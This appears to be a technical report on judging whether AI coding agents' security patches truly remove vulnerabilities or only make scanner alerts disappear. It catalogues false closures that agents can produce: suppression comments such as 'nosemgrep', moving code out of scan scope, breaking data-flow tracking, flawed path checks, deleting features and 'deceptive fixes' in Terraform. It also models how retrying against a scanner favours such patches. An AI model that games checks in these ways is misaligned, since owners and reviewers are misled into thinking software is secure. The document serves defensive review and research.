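# Checking whether an AI agent's security fix removed the vulnerability or only closed the scanner alert

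## What a scanner alert says and how an agent fixes it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the owner did not mean to allow, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on a server. Security scanners are programs that look for these flaws automatically. A scanner reports an alert when one of its rules matches something in the code, a configuration file or a dependency (a package of other people's code that the software uses). GitHub, the code-hosting company, detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities from January through October 2026 by its internal count, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026).

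Vendors now sell AI coding agents to handle these alerts. A coding agent is a language model with tools: it opens files, edits them, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next edit. It often finishes by re-scanning the edited code. This re-scan is an alert check, an automatic test that a patch (a change to the code) passes if the scanner no longer reports the alert. That state is called alert closure. An alert also counts as closed if someone marks it closed. How strongly closure indicates a fix depends on what the scanner originally reported.

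### What an alert asserts

Suppose a shop's website has a search box, and the server pastes whatever the visitor types into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. Typing `lamp` produces the condition `name = 'lamp'`. In an SQL injection attack, the visitor might instead type `' OR '1'='1`. The condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, so the database returns the whole table.

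The source is where untrusted data enters, here the search box. The sink is where that data can do harm, here the call that sends the command to the database. A sanitizer is code between the two that is meant to make the data safe, e.g., by escaping quotation marks. The usual repair is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the search term to the database separately, so the database treats the term only as data.

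CodeQL, GitHub's own scanner, finds flaws of this kind by static analysis, which examines code without running it. It builds a model of the code and searches it with rules called queries. For SQL injection, as GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* explains, the alert flags where the program builds a database query from untrusted data and includes one or more paths by which that data may get there without sanitization. The alert therefore means that at least one unprotected path exists according to the scanner's model of the program and the sources, sinks and sanitizers that the rule recognises.

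A scanner can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alert where no vulnerability exists, for instance because the code uses a sanitization library that CodeQL does not support. A false negative is a vulnerability that the scanner does not report, perhaps because the data enters through a framework that the rule's author did not list as a source. A false positive before the repair leads to an unnecessary edit, but a false negative after the repair is more serious because anyone who relies on the re-scan will think the fix worked when the vulnerability is still there.

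### What "no longer reported" means for each kind of scanner

A static scanner such as CodeQL, Semgrep or SonarQube closes an alert when its rule no longer matches the code, without running the program or attacking it.

A dependency scanner compares the list of a project's packages and their versions with a database of known vulnerabilities. GitHub's coding agent, for example, checks the new packages it adds against the GitHub Advisory Database. The alert closes when the listed version is outside the affected range or the package is no longer listed. This is fairly good evidence that the vulnerability is gone, provided that the database has the correct range and the project doesn't contain another copy of the old code under a different name.

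Scanners for running applications send crafted requests to a live copy of the software and examine the responses, so their alerts come closer to demonstrating a vulnerability than those of other scanners. An alert disappears when the same requests stop producing the response that triggered it. This may happen because the vulnerability was fixed, but also because the scanner failed to log in or the page moved.

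A configuration scanner compares settings with a list of unsafe values. It might flag a Terraform file (a description of cloud infrastructure) that makes a storage folder public. Changing the setting in the file to a safe value clears the alert, but the live system keeps the old setting until someone applies the file.

Scanners built on language models have recently joined these. GitHub's AI Scan covers languages and file types that CodeQL does not, including PHP, shell scripts, Terraform files and Dockerfiles, which define software containers, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026). Its findings on a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code, are advisory and cannot block the change. Later in October, GitHub extended the tool to whole repositories, i.e., all of a project's code (*AI Scan for repositories in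 public preview*, 2026). In its standard form, this wider scan selects files and functions to examine within a time limit, Help Net Security reports. A finding may therefore be missing from a second scan only because that scan examined other code.

### Oracles, plausible patches and correct patches

In software testing, an oracle is any procedure that decides whether a result counts as correct. Here, it decides whether a patch counts as a fix. The alert check, a human reviewer, and a test that replays a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers the vulnerability, are all oracles. An oracle is weak if it often passes patches that are not fixes.

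In the automated repair paper *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) call a patch a candidate until it has been validated, and plausible once it has passed validation from a security perspective. They say a plausible patch may still fail to fix the vulnerability, because the validation may not have been thorough enough. In this report, a plausible patch is one that passes whatever automatic checks were applied to it, whether or not it is correct.

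In one experiment, 96.0% of the candidate patches from VulnFix, a repair tool for C and C++ programs, passed the tests, including a replay of the exploit. When Hu and colleagues examined the plausible patches from VulnFix and two similar tools by hand, they repeatedly found that the tools had made the crashing line unreachable by adding a condition, without repairing the flaw.

A correct patch removes the vulnerability on every path and keeps the software's intended behaviour. *SoK* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), a second survey of the same field, sets a similar standard, requiring that a patch fix the given vulnerability, introduce no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserve the original functionality. Checking the alert helps test the first condition, and checking for new alerts helps test part of the second. *SoK* also cites an earlier finding, from before the present agents, that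 about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% failing to fix the target fully and 5% introducing new vulnerabilities.

### How an alert closes

GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* lists two ways to close an alert: fixing the problem in the code and dismissing the alert. In practice, an alert can also close because the scan stops covering that code.

In the first case, someone edits the code, the next scan finds no match, and GitHub shows the alert as fixed. An alert has a separate status on each branch (a parallel version of the project's code), so it may be fixed on one and open on another. The alert's page shows its status on the default branch. A reviewer checking the patched branch has to look in the page's list of affected branches.

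Dismissing an alert leaves the code unchanged. The dismissal applies to all branches at once, removes the alert from the count of current alerts and prevents the same code from raising it again at the next scan. A user may have an honest reason to dismiss an alert, e.g., that the flagged code runs only in tests, and GitHub records the reason given. Dismissal is one form of suppression, which is any comment, setting or dismissal that stops the scanner from reporting a finding. Suppression can also be a comment in the code, such as `NOSONAR` for SonarQube or `nosemgrep` for Semgrep, which an agent can write as easily as a person can. In Help Net Security's interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira, GitHub's vice-president of product management, advises customers to count verified fixes separately from suppressed alerts.

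Loss of coverage is easier to overlook. A project may have several scanning configurations, each with its own schedule and rules, and more than one can raise the same alert. Unless all of them run regularly, the alert may appear fixed under one configuration and open under another. Users can delete a configuration they consider stale, which also deletes its alerts. If they delete every configuration for the default branch, the branch stays on the list but is no longer scanned. Excluding a folder from the scan or switching off a rule affects the related alerts in much the same way.

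### GitHub's autofix, from single suggestion to agent

GitHub announced its first repair feature, called "code scanning autofix", in November 2023. By March 2024 a public beta covered JavaScript, TypeScript, Java and Python, according to GitHub's *Code scanning now suggests AI-powered autofixes for CodeQL alerts in pull request* (2024). The feature became generally available in August 2024 as Copilot Autofix, named after GitHub's AI assistant. GitHub (2024) reported that developers in the beta fixed vulnerabilities three times faster when they had a suggestion, and twelve times faster for SQL injection. These figures don't measure how many of the fixes were correct.

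The early version made one suggestion per alert. The software sent a language model the alert, general guidance on that type of vulnerability and the code around each step of the path, and the model could edit only the code it had received. To test the feature, GitHub's engineers collected over 1,400 alerts, raised by 63 CodeQL queries in open-source JavaScript and TypeScript projects, at places that the projects' own tests exercised. They applied each suggested fix to a copy of the project and counted it as a success on four conditions:

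- the CodeQL alert was gone;
- no new CodeQL alert had appeared;
- the edited code had no syntax errors;
- none of the project's tests had changed its outcome.

The engineers also occasionally reviewed samples by hand, partly to check whether the automatic verdicts were accurate. GitHub credits this work with tripling the success rate but gives no baseline. The four conditions are stricter than an alert check alone, but a patch can still meet them while an attack continues to work, because ordinary tests seldom include attacks. GitHub used the harness to evaluate the product during development and did not run it on each fix that a customer received.

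Agentic autofix, which entered public preview in July 2026, moved a check of this sort into the repair itself. A user assigns an alert to Copilot, which then goes through the steps that GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* sets out:

1. The agent explores relevant files across the codebase, beyond the one that the alert flags.
2. It writes a proposed fix.
3. It re-runs CodeQL on the result.
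4. If necessary it revises the fix and tries again.
5. It opens a draft pull request for a person to review.

The agent typically takes two to four minutes to generate a fix. The pull request contains a summary of the fix, an explanation of why it closes the alert, and the validation steps the agent took. If the agent cannot validate a fix, or judges the alert to be a likely false positive, it notes this in the pull request, so it helps to read the description before the code.

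The announcement and the documentation differ on the third step. According to the announcement, in a passage that covers both CodeQL and third-party alerts, the agent "reruns the original analysis to confirm the fix closes the alert". GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes a narrower check, in which the agent re-runs CodeQL with the code-scanning query suite, the default set of rules. The agent therefore cannot confirm fixes for alerts from the security-extended suite, a larger set that projects may choose, or from an organisation's own custom queries. GitHub also does not guarantee the quality of fixes for third-party alerts.

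The two descriptions are equivalent for an alert from the default suite, but they differ considerably for other alerts. If the re-run does not include the query that raised the alert, it will not show the alert even if the agent changed nothing. The same is true of a Semgrep alert if only CodeQL runs again. A reviewer who sees "validated with CodeQL" on such a pull request learns at most that the edit triggered none of the default rules.

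GitHub has changed the feature several times since July. In September it extended the agent to code quality findings, such as maintainability problems, in batches of up to 25 (GitHub, *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix*, 2026). The feature became generally available for security alerts on 15 October. *Agentic autofix GitHub* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the released version accepts only alerts on the default branch, handles up to 25 of them in a single pull request, and must first be enabled by an enterprise administrator. Blanco notes that a pull request with 25 mixed fixes is harder to review than one with three. He describes the same validation as in the preview, a re-run of CodeQL to confirm that the alert closes.

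In November, Oliveira gave a broader account, telling Help Net Security that the agent re-runs "our detection engines and the project's tests". Tests would add a check on behaviour that the July announcement did not mention. Using more than one detection engine would also fit the product's current range, because by December the agent was also proposing fixes for AI Scan findings, and CodeQL cannot re-check a finding in PHP, which it does not support. But an executive's summary in an interview is weaker evidence than documentation. The documented limit on query suites dates from the preview period, so an organisation that uses security-extended or custom queries should check the current documentation before relying on the agent's re-run. Oliveira also claimed only that autofix remediates "most of, if not all, vulnerable code paths flagged in alerts", whereas a correct patch has to cover all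 of them and any that the alert did not flag.

Other vendors use much the same design. GitLab's *Cut your vulnerability backlog with agentic remediation* (2026) describes an agent that writes a fix, opens a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) and triggers the project's pipeline, which repeats the project's scans and tests. After a failure, the agent uses the log output to correct its patch and runs the pipeline again. The developer reviewing the fix also sees the agent's rationale and a confidence score.

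### Re-scanning in the research on automated repair

Re-scanning a patched program is an older practice than these products. Hu and colleagues reviewed 64 tools for automated vulnerability repair and divided the work into analyzing the vulnerability, generating a patch and validating it. They list re-scanning, which they call "reinspection", as one of four validation methods.

| Method | What the tool does with the patched program |
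|---|---|
| Reinspection | Scans it again with a static analyser |
| Constraint validation | Uses a logic solver to verify that it satisfies a stated security condition |
| Triggering test | Runs a known exploit against it and sees whether the exploit fails |
| Fuzzing test | Runs it on many generated inputs, in some tools comparing its behaviour with the original's |

Hu and colleagues name seven tools that rely on reinspection. RLFixer, which repairs resource leaks, re-runs the leak detector to check that the earlier leaks are gone. SMARTSHIELD, which repairs smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), uses three separate analysers. ContractTinker, which also repairs smart contracts, uses the language model GPT-4 instead. SmartFix also uses the scanner during the repair, trying combinations of six small edits guided by how many alarms each combination removes. Similarly, an agent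 that revises its patch until CodeQL stops reporting the alert uses the same scanner to guide the repair and to check the result.

According to the survey, the two static methods, reinspection and constraint validation, often produce many false negatives. The rules cover a limited set of patterns, and methods that explore a program's paths one by one encounter more paths than they can follow. Hu and colleagues rate the two methods that execute the program as effective for checking whether the vulnerability remains, but these methods need an exploit and cannot guarantee that the patch has left the software's other behaviour unchanged. Many researchers have not trusted automatic validation alone. Li and colleagues found manual checks, alone or combined with other methods, in 56 of the 79 papers they reviewed. A static alert usually comes with a rule and a location but no exploit, which probably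 explains why the products built on such alerts turned to re-scanning first.

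## Why a closed alert does not show that the vulnerability is gone

Suppose a website lets customers download files from the folder `/srv/files`, and the owner wants a guarantee that no request can make the server open a file anywhere else. A static scanner cannot establish this in general, because computability theory shows that no program can settle such questions for every other program. The scanner's makers therefore have it check whether its model of the code contains an unprotected path, which a machine can determine.

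Scanners are useful because an alert's status often matches whether the vulnerability is still there. A correct patch usually closes the alert, but other edits can close it too, so a closed alert doesn't show that the patch is correct. Below, "false closure" means an alert that closes without a correct patch.

*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) makes a similar point about scanners built on language models. A harness is the software around the model that selects code, filters it and stores the findings. According to Evron, an empty report usually looks the same whether the code is clean, the model examined the vulnerable code and missed the flaw, or the flaw never reached the model or the report. Evron read the source code of 12 open-source harnesses, ran parts of some of them, and mapped 13 points at which they can lose a real vulnerability. He makes no claim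 about how common these losses are. Several of the harnesses run Semgrep or CodeQL, and some of the gaps come from those engines.

Whether a scanner detects a vulnerability also depends on its rules. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that rule-based static analysis was ineffective at detecting vulnerabilities injected into machine-written patches, and that rule coverage significantly affected how well an analyser performed.

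Each edit below can close an alert without correctly fixing the vulnerability. Most also have legitimate uses, so an agent can make them without trying to evade the scanner.

### Suppressing or dismissing the alert

The shortest such edit is a comment:

```python
return eval(data)  # nosemgrep
```

Python's `eval` runs a string as code, so if `data` comes from a visitor, the visitor can run commands on the server. The comment has no effect on the program, but by default it stops Semgrep from reporting the line.

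Tools built on scanners handle suppression comments differently. Evron found that ai-deep-sast, Cisco's wrapper around Semgrep, runs Semgrep without the option to ignore these comments, so it flags the line above only when the comment is absent. Its reports neither mention the suppression nor count the hidden findings. The open-source harness raptor, which Evron helps maintain, disables Semgrep's suppression comments, but similar markers meant for compilers still work in its optional compiler scan. A marked line therefore produces no finding unless Semgrep or CodeQL flags it. Another compiler check in raptor detects these markers and, when one is present, does not treat the absence of a compiler warning as proof of safety.

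Some repair agents suppress alerts by design. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that classifies each SonarQube warning as true or false, then fixes the true ones and suppresses the false ones. To suppress a warning in Java, the agent can add a `//NOSONAR` comment to the line or put a `@SuppressWarnings` annotation on a whole method or class. The agent is prompted to prefer the comment, because an annotation on a class may hide other warnings of the same kind, including those in code added later.

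Adding a `//NOSONAR` comment is a reasonable way to handle false positives, but if the model misclassifies a real vulnerability as one, the agent closes the alert and leaves the vulnerability in place. The comment also silences every warning on its line, so adding it for a harmless warning can hide a serious one.

People may also dismiss alerts that they know to be real. GitHub considers it acceptable to dismiss an alert if fixing it would take more effort than the improvement is worth, so the owner may knowingly leave the vulnerability in place.

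A code comment can also lead a scanner that uses a language model to drop a finding while the vulnerability remains. Evron planted a comment claiming that some vulnerable code was safe, and the harness RepoAudit dropped the finding in one of three runs, which are too few to estimate a rate. Coding agents routinely write comments such as "input validated above" for human readers, and these may influence a model that later scans the code. Some harnesses, such as OpenAI's Codex Security, guard against this by requiring evidence from the source code before suppressing a finding, so a comment alone is not enough.

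### Moving code out of the scan

Scanners skip some files to save time or avoid false alarms. By default, Semgrep ignores minified files (code compressed for browsers) and vendored files (third-party code copied into the project), for example. If an agent moves a vulnerable function into a skipped folder and imports it from there, the program still runs the vulnerable code, but the scanner no longer checks it.

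Evron documents several other exclusions of this kind:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which examines pull requests, drops a file's entire change if `@generated` appears anywhere in it, even if a person wrote the file.
- CodeQL, where it builds its model by watching the project compile, never captures code that the build leaves out.
- OpenAnt, a harness from the security company Knostic, treats code as unused if it cannot trace a route to it from a fixed list of entry points.

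The last of these matters when an agent reorganises code. Suppose that preparing a download is slow, so the agent moves the work into a background job run by Celery, a Python library for such jobs:

```python
@celery_app.task
def prepare_download(name):
    return open(os.path.join("/srv/files", name), "rb").read()
```

The web page now only puts `name` in a queue, and Celery calls the function later. The function is as vulnerable as before, but OpenAnt can discard it as unreachable and report the code as clean, because OpenAnt's list has no entry for Celery tasks.

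Some tools report what they leave out. When run from the command line, OpenAnt skips Python test files by default, but its results file records how many were skipped. Evron counts this as a disclosed loss. A report that shows only a total falling from eight files to seven does not meet his standard, because it doesn't identify the missing file or show that the tool dropped one.

### Losing the data flow

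A scanner may read all the relevant code and still lose track of untrusted data on its way from source to sink. This can happen after an edit that looks like a tidy-up:

```python
# before
open(os.path.join(settings.root, name))

# after
open(settings.root / name)
```

In Python, `/` can join a folder and a file name if the left side is a `Path` object. A CodeQL maintainer, answering a question from Cheap-Cheer (2025), explained that CodeQL follows untrusted data through this operator only if it can determine that the left side is a `Path`. If an agent's fix uses `/` with `settings.root` on the left, and CodeQL cannot follow how `settings.root` gets its value, the alert may close even though the program still opens the same file. The maintainers had already seen this problem in LoLLMs, an open-source project where the type was fairly complex to work out.

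Adding an optional parameter can break the connection too:

```python
def read_file(path, strict=False):
    return open(path, "rb").read()

read_file(user_path)
```

This is valid Python, since the call can omit `strict`. But Evron found that RepoAudit connects a call to a function only if the number of arguments equals the number of parameters. Here the call has one argument and the function has two parameters, so RepoAudit does not track `user_path` into the function. Any finding that depends on that step disappears.

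Neither source measures how often repair agents make such edits, but a reviewer who sees only a small style improvement has little reason to suspect that it also closed the alert.

### Adding a check that the scanner accepts but that is insufficient

Returning to the download page, suppose the original function is this:

```python
@app.route("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args["name"]
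    path = os.path.join("/srv/files", name)
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

A visitor who asks for `report.pdf` gets `/srv/files/report.pdf`. In a file path, `..` means the folder above, so a visitor who asks for `../../etc/passwd` gets `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the server's user accounts. This attack is called path traversal. CodeQL's default suite for Python includes a query for it, `py/path-injection`, so an agent that re-runs the suite also re-runs that query.

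The agent adds a check:

```python
@app.route("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args["name"]
    path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join("/srv/files", name))
    if not path.startswith("/srv/files"):
        abort(403)
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

The function `normpath` resolves the `..` steps in the path, so the request for `../../etc/passwd` becomes `/etc/passwd`. The server refuses it because that path does not start with `/srv/files`. The server refuses an absolute path such as `/etc/passwd` for the same reason.

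Now suppose the server also has a folder called `/srv/files-old`, containing documents that the owner has withdrawn. A visitor asks for `../files-old/x`:

1. `os.path.join` produces `/srv/files/../files-old/x`.
2. `normpath` turns this into `/srv/files-old/x`.
3. `startswith` compares characters, and the first ten characters of this path are `/srv/files`.
4. The check passes and the server sends the file.

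The patch blocks most of the original attack, but an attacker can still reach any other file or folder in `/srv` whose name begins with `files`. If there are none, the attacker gains nothing for now, but the vulnerability becomes exploitable again as soon as someone makes a backup there called `files-2026`.

CodeQL's documentation indicates that the query accepts this check. GitHub's *Module PathInjectionConfig* explains that the query tracks an untrusted path through two states. The path starts as "not normalized". Normalising it changes its state to "normalized, unchecked", and then "an appropriate check of the prefix" makes it safe. Normalisation has to come before the check because `/srv/files/../../etc/passwd` begins with `/srv/files` until the `..` steps are removed.

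The word "appropriate" does not specify whether the prefix must end in a slash. The query's help page, GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, contains an example that closely resembles the agent's patch. The example normalises a path, checks that it starts with `/server/static/images`, without a final slash, and labels the result "GOOD". According to the page, the path is then safe whatever the user enters, which is wrong if a folder such as `/server/static/images-private` exists. The conclusion that CodeQL would close the alert is based on this documentation, not on a scan of the function above.

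CodeQL has a rule for this mistake in Java. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote* describes a default query that flags a prefix check if the folder's path does not end in a slash. A re-scan might therefore catch the error in Java and miss the same error in Python.

A correct version adds the separator:

```python
base = os.path.realpath("/srv/files")
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
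if not path.startswith(base + os.sep):
    abort(403)
```

The path must now start with `/srv/files/`, so the code rejects `/srv/files-old/x`. The code also replaces `normpath` with `realpath`, which follows symbolic links (files that point to other files or folders), so a request cannot use a link inside the download folder to reach a file outside it. Another correct check is `os.path.commonpath([base, path]) == base`, which compares whole folder names. A scanner that recognises only `startswith` as a path check would keep reporting code that uses `commonpath`, and an agent working to close the alert might replace this correct check with an incorrect one.

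Experienced developers make this mistake too:

- CodeAnt AI, a security company, reported it in patool, a Python tool for unpacking archives. patool used `os.path.commonprefix`, which compares characters, where it needed `os.path.commonpath`.
- OpenStack, a large open-source cloud project, had it in the sample code of a guide to preventing path traversal. The bug report, *Docs: limited path traversal bug in example code on how to avoid path traversal*, shows the sample check for the folder `/home/ad` accepting a private key that belongs to the user `admin`. An earlier correction had left stray `startswith` calls in the guide, which the project removed in 2021, according to OpenDev's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal*.
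- Pixee's java-security-toolkit had a similar flaw, as Vulners' *Path Traversal* records.

The remediation advice from another scanner, Bearer, also recommends `startswith` without a final separator (*Unsanitized dynamic input in file path*). An agent that follows a scanner's help text can therefore write the flawed check in good faith.

Java's `File.getName()` returns the last part of a path, so it turns `../../etc/passwd` into `passwd`, and CodeQL treated its result as fully safe. But the last part of a path can itself be `..`, which refers to the folder above. In a 2026 pull request, *Java: Fix File.getName() path sanitizer*, a CodeQL contributor proposed treating the result as safe only when the code also explicitly checks for `..`, because the existing rule had caused CodeQL to miss vulnerabilities. If CodeQL adopts the change, some alerts that closed under the old rule may come back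 even though nobody has changed the code.

### Repairing only the flagged place

An alert names one sink, but the same flaw may exist elsewhere. Suppose the download site also makes preview images:

```python
def download():                    # flagged, now repaired
    return open(safe_path(request.args["name"]), "rb").read()

def make_preview(message):         # never flagged
    return open(os.path.join("/srv/files", message["name"]), "rb").read()
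```

The preview function, `make_preview`, gets its file name from a message queue. If the visitor's input can reach that queue but the scanner does not list the queue as a source of untrusted data, the scanner flags only the first function. Repairing that function closes the alert, but an attacker can still exploit `make_preview`. The scanner never flagged `make_preview`, so a re-scan cannot show that it needs the same repair.

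In configuration files, an agent can also fix the setting that the scanner checks while another setting keeps the same effect. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) gave three language models Terraform files and findings from Checkov, a configuration scanner, and asked for minimal patches. Some findings concerned access rules for Amazon's cloud that contained the wildcard `*`, which stands for every resource. In one repair, the model split an access rule into two parts, one that named specific resources and one that kept the wildcard, so access remained unrestricted. In others, the model moved the wildcard to a position that Checkov's check did not cover.

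Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes". The term refers only to the result, and they had no evidence that any model deliberately evaded a check. Nine of the ten deceptive fixes from the model they studied most closely involved the same Checkov rule, so the study shows that a fix can close an alert and leave the vulnerability in place, but it is weak evidence about other rules. The researchers judged what access remained by reading the repaired rules, without sending requests to a live Amazon account.

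They also describe how the same thing could happen in Kubernetes, a system for running software containers. A scanner flags a container with the setting `privileged: true`, which gives it broad control of the host machine. The agent removes the setting, so the scanner's rule for it passes, but the agent also grants the container a capability called `SYS_ADMIN`, which restores much of the same power.

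### Deleting the feature

An agent can also close the alert by removing the code that does the work:

```python
@app.route("/download")
def download():
    abort(404)
```

A patch that stops the server from opening any file removes the path traversal vulnerability, but it isn't correct, because customers can no longer download anything. Checking whether the alert closed cannot distinguish this patch from a correct one, and the project's own tests will do so only if one of them downloads a file.

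Deletion is sometimes right, for example if nobody has used the page in years, but the owner should make that decision. If the feature was in use, the deletion also tends not to last, because someone under pressure to restore downloads may bring back the old function.

Partial deletion is harder to notice. GitHub's help page for the path query recommends allowing no more than one `.` in a file name and no directory separators. These rules suit a site that stores uploaded photographs in a single folder, but on the download site they would reject `archive.tar.gz` and `2026/report.pdf`, which customers might legitimately request. The scanner would report nothing, and a test that downloads `report.pdf` would pass.

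### How repeated attempts increase false closures

A single false closure may be an accident, but an agent that re-scans and revises its patch until the alert closes is selecting for patches that the scanner does not report, whether or not they remove the vulnerability. AppSec Santa, a security newsletter, argued in August 2026 that the scanner then no longer verifies the fix and becomes the agent's optimisation target. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. The newsletter's argument is about incentives, and it gives no data on agents that revise their patches against a scanner.

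To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an agent receives 200 alerts, half easy and half hard. On each attempt, an easy alert has an 80% chance of a real fix and a 5% chance of a false closure. For a hard alert, the chances are 5% and 15%. If neither happens, the alert stays open and the agent tries again with the same chances.

| Attempts allowed | Alerts closed | Real fixes | False closures | False share of closures |
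|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 85 | 20 | 19% |
| 2 | 134 | 101 | 33 | 24% |
| 3 | 148 | 106 | 42 | 29% |
| 5 | 167 | 111 | 56 | 34% |
| 10 | 189 | 116 | 73 | 38% |

In the first row, one attempt closes 85 easy alerts, 5 of them falsely, and 20 hard alerts, 15 of them falsely. If each attempt has a chance *r* of a real fix and a chance *f* of a false closure, the chance that an alert closes within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r* − *f*)ⁿ. For a hard alert and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

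Within each group, the share of closures that are false is *f* / (*r* + *f*), regardless of *n*. This is 6% for easy alerts and 75% for hard ones. The overall share rises because the agent closes most of the easy alerts on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, which grow from 19% of closures to 47%. If all 200 alerts had the same *r* and *f*, retrying would produce more real fixes and more false closures but leave the false share unchanged.

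Real alerts seem to differ in difficulty. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) tested patches that language models wrote for 64 Java vulnerabilities and found fix rates from 0% for input validation to 45% for infinite loops. This supports dividing alerts into easier and harder groups, although it doesn't test the particular percentages above.

The assumption that attempts are independent is less realistic. An agent that has misunderstood a vulnerability may repeat the same mistake, so further attempts may add fewer closures than the table shows. The agent also sees the result of each scan, which can help it either fix the vulnerability or close the alert without fixing it.

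The main argument for re-scanning is that the results can help the agent reach a real fix. Suppose untrusted data can reach a sink by three routes and the agent's first patch protects only one. The next scan reports the other two, and the agent can protect them as well. In this case, each scan gives the agent information it lacked, and the chance of a real fix rises with each attempt. Even without this improvement, the ten attempts in the table produce 31 more real fixes than a single attempt.

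Suppose feedback raised the chance of a real fix on a hard alert from 5% to 30% on each attempt after the first and left the chance of a false closure at 15%. Ten attempts would then give about 152 real fixes, far more than the 116 in the table, but 24% of closures would be false, compared with 19% after a single attempt. To keep the false share at 19%, feedback would have to raise the chance of a real fix on a hard alert to about 55%. Feedback can also raise the chance of a false closure if the agent learns from it which pattern the rule looks for.

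Real fixes are likely to outnumber false closures, in which the alert closes but the vulnerability remains, when the scanner's rule closely matches the security property and the obvious way to satisfy the rule is the real repair. An example is replacing a SQL command built by joining strings with a parameterized query. False closures are likely to be more common when the rule checks only part of the property, when the agent can add suppressions, or when a real fix depends on information missing from the alert, such as which customers may read which files. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid and colleagues gave the models the finding and the file but did not state the security aim behind the rule. They suggest that this omission, the narrowness of the rule and the examples in the models' training data may explain some of the false closures. The models had only one attempt each, so these false closures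 did not depend on retrying.

A scanner can also keep flagging code after an agent has fixed it correctly. In a reply to the SonarSource forum thread *Zip slip not reported when unzip is done using Java NIO*, Pierre-Loup confirmed that SonarQube had flagged safe code for unpacking archives because of a known limitation in its engine. An agent that must close the alert would keep editing this code, and any edit risks replacing a correct check with one that the scanner merely accepts.

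A patch therefore deserves a closer look from a reviewer if the agent's log shows that the alert closed only after several failed scans. In the invented example, 19% of the closures on the first attempt are false, compared with 63% of those on the second to tenth attempts combined.

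## How often alert checks and stricter judgements disagree

There is little direct evidence on how often alert checks and stricter judgements disagree. The best study would collect security fixes written by coding agents, count how many pass an alert check, and have people judge whether the same patches remove the vulnerability and are fit to merge. None of the studies below does all of this. The study with the most relevant alerts used older models that could not re-run the scanner. The study with the clearest results on current agents tested project rules, most of which have little to do with security.

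The studies report their results differently, but most give enough counts to calculate one common measure. Suppose agents receive 120 alerts and close 100, and a reviewer finds that 85 of those 100 patches are correct. The success rate is 83% by the alert check and 71% by the reviewer. Someone looking at a closed alert needs to know how often the reviewer rejected patches that closed their alerts, which here is 15 out of 100, or 15%. This section calls that percentage the "rejected share".

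### Security alerts from CodeQL

In *PredicateFix*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected real security alerts, starting from 6,027 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities with developers' fixes. They ran CodeQL before and after each fix and kept 117 cases in which the fix had removed an alert: 67 in JavaScript, 33 in Java, 10 in Python and 7 in Ruby.

Six language models then tried to repair each one. The basic prompt contained the alert's name, its description and the surrounding code. A second version added examples of safe code, which the PredicateFix tool chose by examining the CodeQL rule. The tool searched for a condition in the rule that the safe code met. Reversing that condition had to clear the original alert and raise a new one on the safe code. Code that passes this test probably contains what the flagged code lacks.

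The researchers counted a repair as successful if the model produced a valid patch and the alert disappeared. They then inspected these patches and rejected those that removed or broke existing functionality.

| Model | Basic prompt: alert gone | Correct | Rejected share | With examples: alert gone | Correct | Rejected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 59 | 16% | 92 | 75 | 18% |
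| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 49 | 18% | 84 | 66 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 47 | 10% | 88 | 76 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 51 | 12% | 84 | 74 | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 56 | 10% | 91 | 81 | 11% |
| Qwen2 | 55 | 46 | 16% | 85 | 73 | 14% |

Overall, about 85% of the repairs that closed the alert were correct. The examples helped every model make more correct repairs, but also increased the number of incorrect repairs that closed the alert, from 11 to 17 for GPT-4o and from 6 to 10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

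The share of patches that deserved rejection may be higher than reported. Xiao and colleagues describe inspecting for lost functionality but do not report attacking the patched programs. The incomplete `startswith` check in the download example keeps downloads working, so an inspector who looked mainly for broken features could approve it. The researchers also judged patches made with their own tool.

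One of their cases shows how a patch can satisfy the scanner's rule without working on every Java version the program supports. The database software Cassandra had a remote-management server that accepted any object as a login credential, which could let an attacker run code. The developers fixed this with a setting that allows only text. When GPT-4o was given CodeQL's documentation for the rule, it used a different setting that works only from Java 10 onwards, although the project also had to run on Java 8. The CodeQL rule accepts either setting, and the part of it that Xiao and colleagues reproduce doesn't check the Java version. A re-scan could therefore accept GPT-4o's patch.

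People also close alerts by accident. While building the set of 117, Xiao and colleagues discarded 13 developer commits (saved changes) in which an irrelevant edit made the alert disappear, such as a switch to a library that CodeQL did not cover. That is roughly one in ten of the commits they inspected, similar to the rejected share for the better models.

Newer models have since replaced all six, so the success rates are out of date. The researchers also tested the method on 399 alerts from an internal scanner at ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Employees there judged 40% of the repairs made without the examples to be correct, and 69% of those made with them, but the researchers don't report how many alerts those repairs closed.

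### Suppressing real problems

*CodeCureAgent* sorts SonarQube warnings into true and false before fixing or suppressing them. Its headline figures are 96.8% plausible and 86.3% correct. These differ by about ten points but aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all 1,000 warnings, from 106 Java projects, and the second covers only 291 of them, one for each rule that had raised a warning.

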